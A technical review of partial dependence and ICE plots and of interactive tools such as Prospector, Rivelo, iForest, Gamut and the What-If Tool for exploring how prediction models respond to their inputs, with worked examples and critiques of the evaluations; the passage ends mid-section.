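# Interactive partial dependence tools, from one attribute to several

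## Partial dependence before the interactive tools, 2001 to 2015

Partial dependence describes how a trained prediction model responds to its inputs. The analyst chooses one or more inputs, sets them to the same values in every row of a data set, leaves the rest of each row unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of values produces a curve or a surface. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the method in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), and for about fifteen years analysts saw the results mostly as static plots. Since 2016, researchers in visual analytics, a field that combines interactive graphics with automatic data analysis, have built tools that let a user change an input and see how the prediction changes. Most of these tools change one input at a time.

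These models work on tables in which each row is a case, such as one patient, and each column is an attribute, such as age or glucose level. Much of the literature calls cases "instances" and attributes "features". A model learns from past cases with known outcomes, then uses the attributes of a new case to make a prediction, such as a price or a risk score.

With some models, an analyst can read the effect of an attribute from the formula. Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, a paper on a package for the statistical language R, reprints an equation that Harrison and Rubinfeld fitted in 1978 to house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. The equation has one term for each of thirteen attributes. The coefficient of the tax attribute is −0.00042, so adding 100 to that attribute lowers the logarithm of the predicted price by 0.042, whatever the values of the other twelve. Greenwell then fits a random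 forest of 500 decision trees to a corrected version of the same data. The forest predicts well, with an R² of 0.89, but has no such coefficients. To find out how changing an attribute affects the prediction, an analyst has to treat the forest as a black-box model, examining only its inputs and outputs.

### The average over cases

An analyst can easily see how an attribute affects a model's prediction for a single case by changing the attribute's value, running the model again and comparing the two predictions. But the effect may differ from case to case, and a table may hold thousands of cases. Friedman proposed averaging over them.

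Divide the attributes into a chosen set and the rest, and write f(s, r) for the prediction when the chosen attributes have the values s and the rest have the values r. The partial dependence on the chosen set is the expected value of f(s, r) when s stays fixed and r varies as it does in the population. The data supply an estimate:

PD(s) = [f(s, r₁) + f(s, r₂) + … + f(s, rₙ)] / n

Here r₁ to rₙ are the n cases' actual values for the remaining attributes. The chosen set can be any size. Its size is the order of the partial dependence, as Angelini, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) use the term in *A Visual Analytics Conceptual Framework for Explorable and Steerable Partial Dependence Analysis*. First-order partial dependence varies one attribute, and second-order varies two.

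Greenwell sets out the calculation for one attribute in a form that anyone with a trained model can follow:

1. Choose a grid, meaning the list of values at which to test the attribute.
2. Copy the data and overwrite the attribute's whole column with the first value on the grid.
3. Run the model on every row of the altered copy.
4. Average the predictions. This gives one point of the curve.
5. Do the same for each remaining value on the grid, and plot the averages against the grid.

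To compute a second-order partial dependence, the analyst overwrites two columns, once for every pair of grid values. The procedure doesn't depend on the model's internals, so Friedman could recommend it for neural networks, support vector machines and any other black box, although the 2001 paper was about boosted decision trees. Because the procedure overwrites a column without regard to the other columns, it can produce impossible cases when attributes correlate.

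The grid is a matter of choice. Angelini and colleagues list the usual options: every distinct value in the training data, a number of equally spaced values, or a set of percentiles. The choice affects the running time a good deal. In Greenwell's Boston data the average number of rooms takes 446 distinct values, so a full grid requires 446 passes over 506 rows, about 226,000 predictions for one curve. Thirty equally spaced values require about 15,000, and Greenwell considers a reduced grid of this sort quite adequate. (Each further attribute multiplies the count.)

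For models built from decision trees, Friedman also gives a shortcut that doesn't require going back to the data. The calculation goes down each tree from the root, starting with a weight of 1. At a split on a chosen attribute, it follows the branch for the chosen value. At a split on any other attribute, it follows both branches and divides the weight between them in proportion to the number of training cases that went each way. The partial dependence is the weighted average of the values at the ends of the branches.

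### A small example, and the curves behind the average

A model with two attributes is enough to show what the average does. Let the model be f(x, y) = x + y + xy, and let the data be the four cases in which x and y each equal −1 or 1. The grid for x has the same two values.

| Case | x | y | Prediction | Prediction with x set to −1 | Prediction with x set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
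| B | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Average | | | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The bottom row holds the first-order partial dependence of x, which rises from −1 to 1. Moving x from −1 to 1 adds nothing to the prediction for cases A and C and adds 4 for B and D, but an analyst who sees only that row would conclude that it adds 2.

Each row of the last two columns is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows the prediction for one case as one attribute varies and the others keep their actual values. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) named these curves, and the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* published the paper in January 2015. The algorithm is the one above without the averaging. The analyst keeps all n predictions at each grid value and joins those that belong to the same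 case. Averaging the n curves gives the first-order partial dependence. In the example, the ICE curves for x are flat at −1 when y is −1, and rise from −1 to 3 when y is 1.

Friedman had suggested something similar in 2001 as a check on the average. He proposed fixing the remaining attributes at the values of a few randomly selected training cases, drawing the resulting functions, and comparing them with the partial dependence. Goldstein and colleagues made these curves the main display and drew one for every case.

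### Interaction

The two kinds of ICE curve differ because x and y interact. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines two attributes as interacting if changing one alters the prediction by an amount that depends on the value of the other. When two attributes do not interact, their second-order partial dependence is the sum of the two first-order ones, provided that each function is first shifted to have a mean of zero.

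The example fails this test. The following table gives its second-order partial dependence, which is the same as the model because there are only two attributes and none are left to average over.

| | y = −1 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | −1 | −1 |
| x = 1 | −1 | 3 |

By symmetry, the first-order partial dependence of y also rises from −1 to 1. All the means are already zero. Adding the two lines gives −2, 0, 0 and 2, which differ from the table by 1 in every cell. The difference is exactly the term xy. The simpler model x + y, which has no interaction, has the same two first-order lines over these four cases, so both models produce identical pairs of line charts.

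Averaging can hide an effect entirely, as well as blur its size. If we drop the x and y terms from the formula and keep only xy, the ICE curve for x falls from 1 to −1 when y is −1, and rises from −1 to 1 when y is 1. The partial dependence is zero throughout, although x affects the prediction for every case. As Angelini and colleagues point out, a flat line can therefore mean either that the attribute has no influence or that it has opposite effects on different groups of cases, which cancel out.

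Friedman knew that the average is a good summary only when the effect of the chosen attributes does not depend too strongly on the others. In the 2001 paper, he says the average describes the effect completely when the model is either the sum or the product of a function of the chosen attributes and a function of the others. This is correct for sums but needs a qualification for products. For example, if the model is xy and y averages to zero, the partial dependence on x is zero everywhere. When the average of the second factor is not zero, the curve shows only the shape of the effect, whose size varies from case to case.

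Goldstein and colleagues produced the cancelling effect with boosted trees trained on 1,000 simulated cases. The cases had three attributes, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome fell by 5 for each one-unit increase in the second attribute if the third was negative, and rose by 5 otherwise. The partial dependence on the second attribute was nearly flat, but a plain scatterplot of the raw data showed that this was misleading. The ICE curves separated into a rising set and a falling set.

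Their example from a clinical trial matters more because nobody knew the answer beforehand. The data covered 156 patients with depression who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and the outcome was a symptom score after 15 weeks. A conventional linear analysis had found no significant difference between the treatments. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a flexible tree-based model using the treatment and 37 other attributes, then varied the treatment. The partial dependence was again flat, but the individual curves crossed. Depending on the patient, switching treatment moved the predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction, almost a fifth of the range of scores in the data. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

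If a set of ICE curves lie on top of one another, the other attributes make no difference to the prediction. If the curves are parallel, the other attributes change the level of the prediction but not the effect of the varied attribute. Curves of different shapes indicate an interaction. Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them all to a common starting point, which they call a centred ICE plot. On the Boston data, this plot showed that the predicted price rises with the age of the houses in some tracts and falls in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. The price tended to rise in tracts with larger houses.

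An interaction in a model may not exist in the real world. A flexible model fitted to noisy data will produce some unevenness among its ICE curves, and Friedman and Popescu warn that even an accurate model can contain spurious interactions when attributes correlate strongly. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test. The analyst builds 19 artificial data sets in which the attribute has a purely additive effect, trains the same kind of model on each, and hides the real ICE plot among the 19 artificial ones. A viewer who picks out the real plot has evidence of interaction at the 5% level. In the depression data, the real plot was easy to find. For a neural network trained on ratings of white wine, the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones, and Goldstein and colleagues claimed only modest evidence that acidity interacts with other attributes.

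### Static plots and what they left out

The standard display of first-order partial dependence is a line chart, with the attribute on the horizontal axis and the average prediction on the vertical axis. Friedman adds marks along the base at the attribute's deciles to show where the cases are, and uses bars instead of a line for categorical attributes. An ICE plot draws one thin line per case on the same axes, often with the average as a thicker line on top.

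For two attributes, Friedman proposes contour plots or a surface drawn in perspective. Greenwell's package draws a heatmap by default, with one attribute on each axis and colour for the average prediction. On a heatmap of the small example, three of the four cells would have the same colour and the fourth would stand out. Friedman's analysis of 13,317 garnets, a mineral found in rocks of the earth's mantle, has much the same pattern on a larger scale. The model estimates the titanium in each garnet from ten other chemical concentrations and the geological setting. Gallium and zirconium were the two most influential attributes, and their joint plot shows that each has little effect when the other is at its lowest and more effect as the other increases. Two line charts would have shown only two rising averages. Where a model has no interactions, line charts are enough. In Friedman's second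 data set, 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco area, a model of income without interactions predicted about as well as more complicated ones, and its first-order plots described it fully.

A plot of two attributes uses both axes of the page, leaving none for a third. Greenwell can show a third by cutting it into bands and drawing a separate heatmap for each, but Friedman advised plotting only one or two attributes, chosen from the most influential. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives the same advice, citing the limits of human perception. According to Greenwell, the early R package for random forests plotted one attribute at a time, while the one for boosted trees accepted any set of attributes, but each worked only with its own kind of model.

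For all these plots, the analyst had to choose the attributes, the grid and the data before seeing anything, and answering a question that the plot raised meant running the code again. Someone who could program could edit a row and call the model again, but nobody could get that information from the plot itself. Angelini and colleagues observe that authors who use partial dependence usually just print the plots as static evidence of how a model behaves.

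This was most limiting for examining single cases. A partial dependence plot shows no individual cases, while an ICE plot shows each one as a line among hundreds or thousands of others. Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of their 5,000 wines to keep the plot legible. In 2019 Britton still complained, in *VINE*, that the lines cover one another and that no earlier work let users inspect the curve of a single case. Readers also could not make up a case, such as a patient with slightly lower glucose and a higher age, and immediately see the prediction for it. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, considered such probing particularly promising and noted that it was much rarer than working with training or test data.

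The commercial statistics package JMP was an exception. O'Reilly's *Profiler Overview*, an extract from a guide to JMP 11, describes a screen with one small chart for each attribute. Each chart traces the prediction as that attribute varies and the others stay at their current values. The user drags a dotted line to change a value, and the program redraws all the traces in real time. With the small example and y at 1, the trace for x would climb from −1 to 3, and dragging y down to −1 would flatten it. Each trace is in effect the ICE curve of a single case that the user has made up. It is not averaged over a data set, so it does not show how many real cases behave the same way.

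## Prospector makes partial dependence interactive, 2016

In *Interacting with Predictions*, Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) presented Prospector, a visual analytics system, at the human–computer interaction conference CHI. Prospector draws partial dependence plots for a whole data set. It also lets an analyst change the values in one patient's record and see how the predicted risk changes. It is intended for data scientists who train models on medical records and then have to work out what the models do. Perer's slides on this and related tools, *Data-Driven Healthcare*, describe the usual report on such a model as a list of the top attributes and their weights. A reader cannot tell from that list how particular values of an attribute affect the prediction, or use it to test ideas on the model.

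### The plot, the histogram and the glucose valley

The plot for the whole data set is a line chart of the kind Friedman drew. A histogram below it shows the attribute's values in the input data. Perer illustrates the calculation with a table of eight patients. When the body mass index of all eight is set to 30, the model predicts that seven will be sick, so the partial dependence at that value is 7/8. The table lists a glucose level of 0 for two of the patients, which is impossible in a living person, so the measurement is presumably missing.

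Missing glucose values also explain the best-known finding made with Prospector, which Krause, Perer and Enrico Bertini reported in a 2016 workshop paper. The plot had a valley where patients with average glucose received a low risk score, although an analyst would expect the score to rise with glucose. Taken at face value, the curve would mean that average glucose is safer than slightly lower glucose.

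The histogram showed that most of the patients had exactly the average value, which suggested a different explanation. Many records had no glucose measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled each gap with the average of the measured values, a common way of handling missing data. The model could not distinguish patients with no measurement from those whose glucose really was average.

To see how this produces a valley, suppose that 800 patients have no glucose measurement and that 40 of them, or 5%, develop diabetes. Another 50 patients have measured values close to the average, and 10 of them, or 20%, develop it. Filling the gaps with the average puts all 800 patients at a single point on the glucose axis. A flexible model that fits the data closely will predict a risk of about 5% at that point and about 20% on either side.

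According to Krause and colleagues, the valley appears because so many values are missing that the outcome does not depend on glucose at the average value. This explains why the curve departs from its trend there, but not why it goes down. For the curve to go down, patients whose glucose was not measured must have developed the disease less often than measured patients with values near the average. That is plausible, since doctors tend to order tests for people they are worried about.

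The finding is a good argument for putting the histogram under the curve, but a weaker one for interactivity, because a static plot could have revealed the same thing. Friedman put decile marks along the base of his plots, and with most patients at a single value, more than half of those marks would have fallen on the same point. An interactive tool makes the search faster, since an analyst can look through many attributes without writing code for each one.

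Krause, Perer and Ng evaluated Prospector with a case study in which a team of data scientists tried to improve models that detect the onset of diabetes from electronic medical records. According to Perer, the study covered about 4,000 patients and involved five data scientists over four months. Working on a real problem for that long is a more demanding test than spending an hour on a prepared task in a laboratory, and it allows time for odd results like the glucose valley to turn up. But the team was small, and the study does not show what they would have found with ordinary plots and their own code. It supports the claim that one team of specialists could use Prospector, which is narrower than Perer's conclusion, based on his experience with several tools, that visualization has a strong role in predictive tasks.

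### One patient as a list of coloured bars

For a single patient, Prospector replaces the line charts with a scrollable list of horizontal bars, one for each attribute. Each position along a bar represents a value of the attribute, and its colour shows the predicted risk for that value. A circular marker shows the patient's current value. As the analyst drags the marker, the prediction changes in real time. If Prospector has information about which values are impossible, it greys them out, and a marker dropped on one snaps back to the last possible value.

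The profiler in JMP already let users drag a value and see the curves change, but it gave each attribute its own small chart. A coloured strip takes up much less height, so more attributes fit on the screen. It is harder to read precisely, though, because people judge the height of a line more accurately than the shade of a colour.

The survey *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) describes the bars as a colour version of the partial dependence plot. They share the plot's form, but a bar for one patient need not show an average. *Identifying and ranking risk factors using trained predictive models*, an IBM patent by Krause, Ng and Perer filed on 3 May 2016 and granted in June 2022, describes a calculation for individual patients. The method runs the model on altered copies of a patient's record, which gives that patient's ICE curve for each attribute. Prospector's emphasis on single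 patients suggests that it colours its bars this way, in which case each bar is an ICE curve drawn as a strip.

The difference matters when attributes interact. In the model x + y + xy from the previous section, a bar for x coloured by the average would look the same for every case, while one coloured by the ICE curve would be a solid colour whenever y is −1. An analyst who wants to know what would change the prediction for a particular patient needs the ICE version.

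IBM normally takes the grid for each attribute from values in the patient database, to avoid spending time running the model on unrealistic inputs. The grid can instead be a continuous range between the lowest and highest observed values. In IBM's example, LDL cholesterol ranges from 80 to 450 mg/dL, and the method could test 96.7 even if no patient had that exact level.

### Local importance and impactful changes

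By Perer's estimate, medical databases can contain tens of thousands of attributes, so the order of the bars determines which ones an analyst will see. Buttons at the top of the list change the order. One option sorts the attributes by the weights the model assigns to them, if it has any. But these weights describe the model as a whole, and an attribute that matters a lot in general may make no difference to the prediction for the patient on the screen. Prospector therefore offers two other orders that depend on the patient, local importance and impactful changes.

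IBM defines both terms in the patent. Local importance depends on the range of predictions that an attribute can produce for a patient, with more weight on values close to the patient's actual one. An impactful change is "the smallest change needed to have the largest change" in the predicted outcome. Taken literally, this asks for two incompatible things, since the largest effect often requires a large change. IBM resolves the conflict with a formula. For each attribute f, the method looks for the value x that maximises

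|pred_f(x) − pred_f(x_f)| × [1 / (σ_f √(2π))] × e^(−(x − x_f)² / (2σ_f²))

Here x_f is the patient's actual value, pred_f(x) is the prediction for the patient when f is set to x, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the attribute in the database. The first factor is the size of the effect on the prediction. The other two make up a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the patient's actual value, so the weight falls as x moves away from it. Because the distance is divided by the standard deviation, a change of 20 units counts as smaller for an attribute that varies widely than for one that hardly varies.

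A made-up patient has a glucose level of 160 and a predicted risk of 0.90, in a database where glucose has a standard deviation of 30. The table leaves out the middle factor of the formula, which is the same in every row.

| New glucose level | Predicted risk | Change in risk | Weight | Change × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
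| 120 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The method picks a glucose value of 140. Lowering it to 100 would reduce the predicted risk much further, but the formula treats a change of two standard deviations as too large. When the analyst sorts by impactful changes, Prospector marks the suggested value on each bar with a white circle, next to the marker for the patient's current value.

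IBM also describes two variants. One drops the absolute value, so the method searches only for changes that lower the risk or only for changes that raise it. The other fixes the size of the effect in advance and finds the smallest change that achieves it.

The patent does not fully separate the two measures. IBM introduces the formula as a way to determine local importance, but it returns a value of the attribute, which is an impactful change. The obvious way to rank attributes, by the maximum each one reaches, would make the ranking depend on units if the middle factor stays in. Converting glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L divides every value, and so the standard deviation, by about 18. The weights in the table stay the same, but the middle factor becomes about 18 times larger, so glucose would move up the ranking. Adding up the weighted effects over the whole range of values, instead of taking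 the maximum, would avoid this problem and better fit IBM's verbal description of local importance.

### Several markers, but one attribute to a bar

An analyst who has dragged one marker can go on to drag another, and in this way can change as many of a patient's values as there are bars. Perer's slides contain an example. A patient with seven diabetes diagnoses, a body mass index of 22 and a glucose level of 160 has a risk score of 0.95. With the body mass index at 20 and glucose at 140, the score is 0.45. (The patient is evidently invented, since the other two attributes are teeth and eyebrows.)

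Perer gives only the scores before and after both changes. The drop of 0.50 might be the sum of two separate effects, come almost entirely from glucose, or depend on the two changes occurring together. An analyst using Prospector could find out by moving the markers one at a time and noting the score after each move. The lower score is also only the model's prediction, and the model was trained on records of different people. Those records don't guarantee that a patient who lowers their glucose to 140 will reduce their actual risk by the same amount.

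Prospector can show the prediction for any combination of values, but the analyst has to think of the combination and set it up by hand. The tool helps with this search only one attribute at a time. Each bar shows what happens when one attribute changes and the others stay at fixed values. The suggested changes have the same limit, because every altered copy of a patient in IBM's method differs from the original in exactly one value. Making all the changes marked by white circles at once would produce a combination that the method had never tested.

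This can leave an analyst with no indication of which attributes to change. In the small example, case A has x = −1 and y = −1, and the model x + y + xy gives it a prediction of −1. Changing either x or y alone to 1 leaves the prediction at −1. Both bars would be a single solid colour, both attributes would have a local importance of zero, and there would be no impactful change to suggest. Yet changing both x and y to 1 raises the prediction to 3. An analyst would discover this only by dragging one marker, with nothing in the display to suggest it, and then dragging the other.

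Testing pairs of attributes automatically would close this gap, but the number of predictions grows quickly with every attribute added. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes Prospector's main idea as observing how the output varies when one variable changes at a time. *FINCH* (2025), which introduces a tool for displaying interactions, credits Prospector with combining explanations of the whole model and of single cases, but notes that Prospector has no functions for interactions among several attributes.

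### Items, single features and multiple features

In the workshop paper, Krause and colleagues place Prospector in a wider scheme. They first separate tools that display a model's internal structure, such as the branches of a decision tree, from tools that display only its behaviour. They then list three ways of observing behaviour, using "item" for a case and "feature" for an attribute:

- Items to outcome: the user makes up a case with chosen properties and sees what the model predicts for it.
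- Single feature to outcome: the user examines how the values of one attribute relate to the prediction.
- Multiple features to outcome: the display represents how many attributes and their values relate to the prediction.

Krause and colleagues use Prospector as their example of "single feature to outcome", because its basic element, partial dependence, relates the values of one attribute to the prediction. They also use it to illustrate simulated data, since users can drag the sliders to create a fictional patient, which is "items to outcome" by their own definition. The scheme therefore works better for sorting the parts of a tool than for sorting whole tools. Prospector's plots, bars and suggestions deal with single attributes, while its markers let users test the model on made-up cases.

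Their example of "multiple features to outcome" is a second system, Class Signatures. It works with models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from a large number of yes-or-no attributes, and the example in the paper concerns hospital patients and the medications they take. Many phenomena have more than one cause, so two groups of patients may receive the same prediction for different reasons. A single ranking of attributes by importance would mix those reasons together. Class Signatures tries to separate them in four steps:

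1. Model: train a classifier that gives each patient a score.
2. Contrast: let the user choose a high and a low threshold, and discard the patients whose scores lie between them. Charts of the model's accuracy at different thresholds help with the choice.
3. Cluster: divide the high-scoring patients into groups with similar attribute values, and do the same separately for the low-scoring ones.
4. Rank: order the attributes in each group by how well they distinguish it from all the other groups.

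The display is a table with a column for each group and a row for each medication. In each cell, a bar extends to the right for the percentage of the group that takes the medication and to the left for the percentage that does not. The colour of the bar shows how many of these patients had the outcome, and a darker background marks a medication that is more distinctive of the group. A user can read down a column to form a rule, for example that patients who take two particular drugs and not a third tend to receive a high score.

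Such a rule involves several attributes, while each bar in Prospector covers only one. However, the user has to infer the rule from separate percentages for each medication. If half of a group takes one drug and half takes another, the bars look the same whether the same patients take both or no patient does. Clustering similar patients reduces this problem but does not remove it. Krause and colleagues offer no user study of Class Signatures, and they describe their two systems as "initial anecdotal evidence" that a model can be interpretable without being less accurate.

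Class Signatures also describes only the combinations that occur among patients the model has already scored, whereas partial dependence and Prospector's markers test values that a patient does not have. A user could learn from Class Signatures that high-scoring patients often take two drugs together, but not what the model would predict for one of those patients without those drugs.

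## More tools that vary one attribute, 2017 to 2019

Class Signatures described groups of patients as the data recorded them. *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations* (Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues, 2017) describes Rivelo, a system that tests what happens when a record changes. Josua Krause and Enrico Bertini, who had both reported on Class Signatures, helped build Rivelo, and it takes the same sort of data, with yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no prediction. Three more systems followed by 2019: iForest for random forests, Gamut for models without interactions, and the What-If Tool for nearly any model. Rivelo and these three systems all let an analyst consider several attributes in some way, but they calculate or draw the effects of attributes one at a time.

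### Rivelo and the search for attributes to remove

Rivelo explains the prediction for each case separately. An explanation is the smallest set of attributes that would have to be absent from the case for the predicted label to change. If the case is a review of a doctor, the attributes are words, and the explanation might be "great" and "recommend". The search adapts a method that David Martens and Foster Provost designed for classifying documents:

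1. Remove each attribute present in the case on its own, and note how the model's score changes.
2. Leave out the attribute whose removal moves the score furthest towards the threshold between the two labels.
3. Repeat with the remaining attributes until the label changes.

The original method finds no explanation when no single removal moves the score in the right direction. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains "great" or "recommend". If a review contains both, removing either word alone changes nothing. Prospector's bars fail in the same way for case A of the small example, where the prediction moves only if x and y both change. Tamagnini and colleagues address this by removing words at random when no single removal has an effect. Once "great" is gone, removing "recommend" changes the label. A clean-up step then puts back any word whose removal did not help.

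An explanation in Rivelo can therefore contain several attributes, and the tool draws no partial dependence curves. Angelini and colleagues still count it among the tools that consider only first-order partial dependence. That fairly describes the search, which compares single removals at each step, but not the resulting explanation.

The display also starts from single attributes. A list ranks them by the number of explanations that contain them, with a coloured dot for the share of positive predictions and a bar for the number of errors. The analyst can select one or more attributes to see the explanations that contain them, then open the original records.

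Tamagnini and colleagues tried this on 4,356 Yelp reviews of doctors, about three-quarters of them positive. They turned 2,965 words into yes-or-no attributes and trained a random forest to predict whether a review was positive. The search and clean-up took about three hours, so Rivelo has to run them in advance. Explanations of at most five words covered 64% of the reviews before the clean-up and 76.5% after.

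The word "Dr." often led to a positive prediction. Judging from the reviews, this was probably because satisfied patients tended to name their doctor, while dissatisfied ones wrote "the doctor". The word "great" caused some errors because the forest missed sarcasm and the phrase "not great". Missing "not great" means missing an interaction, since the effect of "great" should depend on whether "not" comes before it. Tamagnini and colleagues found this problem by reading the misclassified reviews, not from the ranking of single words.

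Rivelo's designers ran no user study, so the example shows only what they could find with their own tool. Rivelo also cannot handle numerical attributes, and the designers suggest borrowing techniques from Prospector for these. The project's repository, nyuvis' *rivelo*, points to a demo but contains no code.

### iForest

A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, and a case follows a separate path through each one. *iForest* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) displays these paths as well as the predictions, so it needs access to the trees and does not work on a black box. It accepts only forests that predict one of two classes.

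iForest gives the analyst three views. An overview maps each case as a circle, using t-SNE, a technique that tries to place similar cases close together. A second view has a cell for each attribute, with a partial dependence line aligned with a chart of the data distribution, much as in Prospector. iForest also shows the distribution of split points, the values at which the trees divide the cases. A forest's prediction can change only when an attribute crosses one of these values, so the line must be flat wherever there are no splits. If the diabetes model behind Prospector's glucose valley had been a forest, an analyst would probably have seen splits clustered on either side of the average glucose value.

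The third view shows the paths of a single case as circles on another map. The analyst draws a loop around a group of circles to see which attribute values those paths require. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one path requires A to be below 0.5 and C to be between 1.5 and 3.5, while another requires A to be below 0.5 and C to be above 2.5. Each path is a condition on both attributes together, but the summary puts A and C in separate cells, so an analyst looking at a large group of paths could not tell from it which range of A went with which range of C. Another chart lays out the ranges by their depth in the trees.

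So iForest contains information about combinations of attributes, in the paths, but its partial dependence lines and its summaries deal with one attribute each.

Zhao and colleagues worked through two examples, one with 891 Titanic passengers and one with 1,000 German bank accounts. They also gave ten tasks to ten people from a university and an industrial research laboratory. Their chart of completion times stops at 30 seconds, which suggests that the tasks were short. Such a study can show that people can read the display, but not that they understand a forest better than they would with other tools. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) notes that the participants were students and research scientists, although an explanation should make sense to specialists in the field the data come from. It also criticises the t-SNE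 map because some cases that are outliers for the classifier do not stand out from their neighbours on the map.

### Gamut and models without interactions

Gamut avoids the problem of interactions by accepting only models that have none. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, presented it at CHI as an interface to generalized additive models. Such a model adds up one term for each attribute:

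prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve of almost any shape that the model learns from the data. If x₁ changes from a to b, the prediction changes by f₁(b) − f₁(a), whatever the values of the other attributes. The ICE curves for x₁ are therefore all parallel, and their average has the same shape. If the curve shows that a third bedroom adds $10,000 to the predicted price of a house, it adds that much for every two-bedroom house. With an ordinary partial dependence curve, $10,000 might be the average of $0 for some houses and $20,000 for others.

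For yes-or-no predictions, the sum is normally the logarithm of the odds, and the curves are exact on that scale. The same step along a curve changes the probability more for a case near 50% than for one near 0 or 100%.

Hohman and colleagues contrast these curves with partial dependence, which they describe as averaging over the other attributes and assuming that attributes are uncorrelated. The contrast is between models, because Friedman's procedure applied to an additive model returns f₁ shifted by a constant. The average over the other terms is the same at every grid value, however strongly the attributes correlate. Correlation does matter during training, when the fitting method has to divide a shared effect between attributes such as floor area and number of rooms.

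The curves are also exact only as a description of the model. If the true outcome is x + y + xy, as in the small example, the best-fitting additive model is x + y. Gamut would display that model's two straight lines accurately, but a user couldn't tell from them that the xy term was missing. Hohman and colleagues chose additive models partly because, with modern training methods, they perform competitively with more complex models on tabular data. Where they do, leaving out interactions loses little accuracy.

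The analyst works with three linked views. The first has a line chart for each selected attribute, with a histogram below it and a dot for the current case. The second is a waterfall chart, which starts from the average prediction and adds the contribution of each attribute in turn to reach the prediction for the current case. Two houses in the example have predicted prices of $190,606 and $188,620, but the rating for overall quality adds $22,295 to one predicted price and takes $14,340 off the other. The third is a table of the data, which the analyst can sort by similarity to the current case.

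To test Gamut, Hohman and colleagues invited 200 randomly chosen data scientists at Microsoft, received 33 replies and selected 12. Half of them had a year's experience with machine learning, and the rest had at least three. Each spent an hour and a half with the researchers and explored two models, one that predicted a number and one that predicted one of two classes. For each model they answered about ten prepared questions and some of their own.

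All 12 participants answered the questions successfully and wanted to use Gamut on their own data. Average ratings for the system and its views ranged from 6.0 to 6.67 on a seven-point scale. Novices tended to use the explanations of single cases, people with more experience used the curves more, and the most expert switched easily between the two. One participant noticed from the waterfall charts that many small contributions could add up to a substantial part of a prediction, so looking only at the top few attributes is risky.

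These are good results for usability, but the study had no comparison group. Hohman and colleagues note that people normally study additive models by leafing through printed curves, but they did not test whether participants could have answered the same questions from printouts. They wrote the prepared questions to exercise Gamut's features, and the participants were volunteers from a pool in which only one in six people had replied. They also saw that participants tended to rationalise an explanation without first asking whether it was correct, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they understood the models well.

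A participant with a PhD in statistics worried about correlated attributes and suggested adding interaction terms. Models extended with terms for pairs of attributes already existed, but each pair needs a surface instead of a line. Hohman and colleagues left how to display these surfaces as an open design problem.

### The What-If Tool

The What-If Tool, from Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR), accepts a much wider range of models. The user supplies a sample of data and a trained model, which can predict a number, one of two classes or one of several. The tool treats the model as a black box. It runs in TensorBoard, the dashboard for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, or in a programming notebook. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) report in *The What-If Tool* that it can handle about 100,000 rows of tabular data on an ordinary laptop.

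The running example uses census records of 500 people and two models, a neural network and a linear classifier, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Each person is shown as a dot on the right of the screen. Clicking a dot opens that person's record on the left, where the analyst can change any number of values and run the models again. The two models' predictions differ for one person with capital gains of $3,411, whom the network scores at 0.336. When the analyst raises the capital gains to $20,000, the network's score rises to 0.991.

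The analyst can also ask for the nearest counterfactual, which in this tool is the most similar real person in the data who received the other prediction. For the person in the example, the counterfactual is slightly younger, works longer hours and has no capital gains. This is surprising, because raising the original person's capital gains had just changed the prediction.

The partial dependence plots help resolve the puzzle. The tool draws a local and a global plot for each attribute. The local plot varies the attribute for the selected case only, so it is what this report calls an ICE curve. The global plot averages over all the cases. According to PAIR's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots*, the neural network's global curve falls as capital gains rise from $0 to $3,000, although much higher gains raise the score. About 90% of people in the data have capital gains of zero, and PAIR suggests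 that the network treats zero as carrying no information. The pattern resembles Prospector's glucose valley, where one very common value also meant something different from the values near it.

For a numerical attribute, the default grid has ten equally spaced values between the lowest and the highest in the data. This can be too coarse: if capital gains run from $0 to $100,000, the grid values are about $11,000 apart, and a dip near $3,000 falls between the first two. The analyst can set a narrower range, but has to suspect first that something is there. For categorical attributes, the tool uses the most common categories. A button sorts the plots by how much the prediction varies, with the largest variation first. Like Prospector's local importance, this order misses attributes that matter only in combination, such as those of case A.

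### How the tool measures similarity

To find the nearest counterfactual, the tool calculates the distance between the selected case and every case with a different prediction. For a numerical attribute, the distance is the difference between the two values divided by the attribute's standard deviation. For a categorical attribute, it is zero if the two cases have the same category, and otherwise the probability that two cases drawn from the data would have the same category. The tool then either adds up these distances (the L¹ norm, which is the default) or takes the square root of the sum of their squares (the L² norm).

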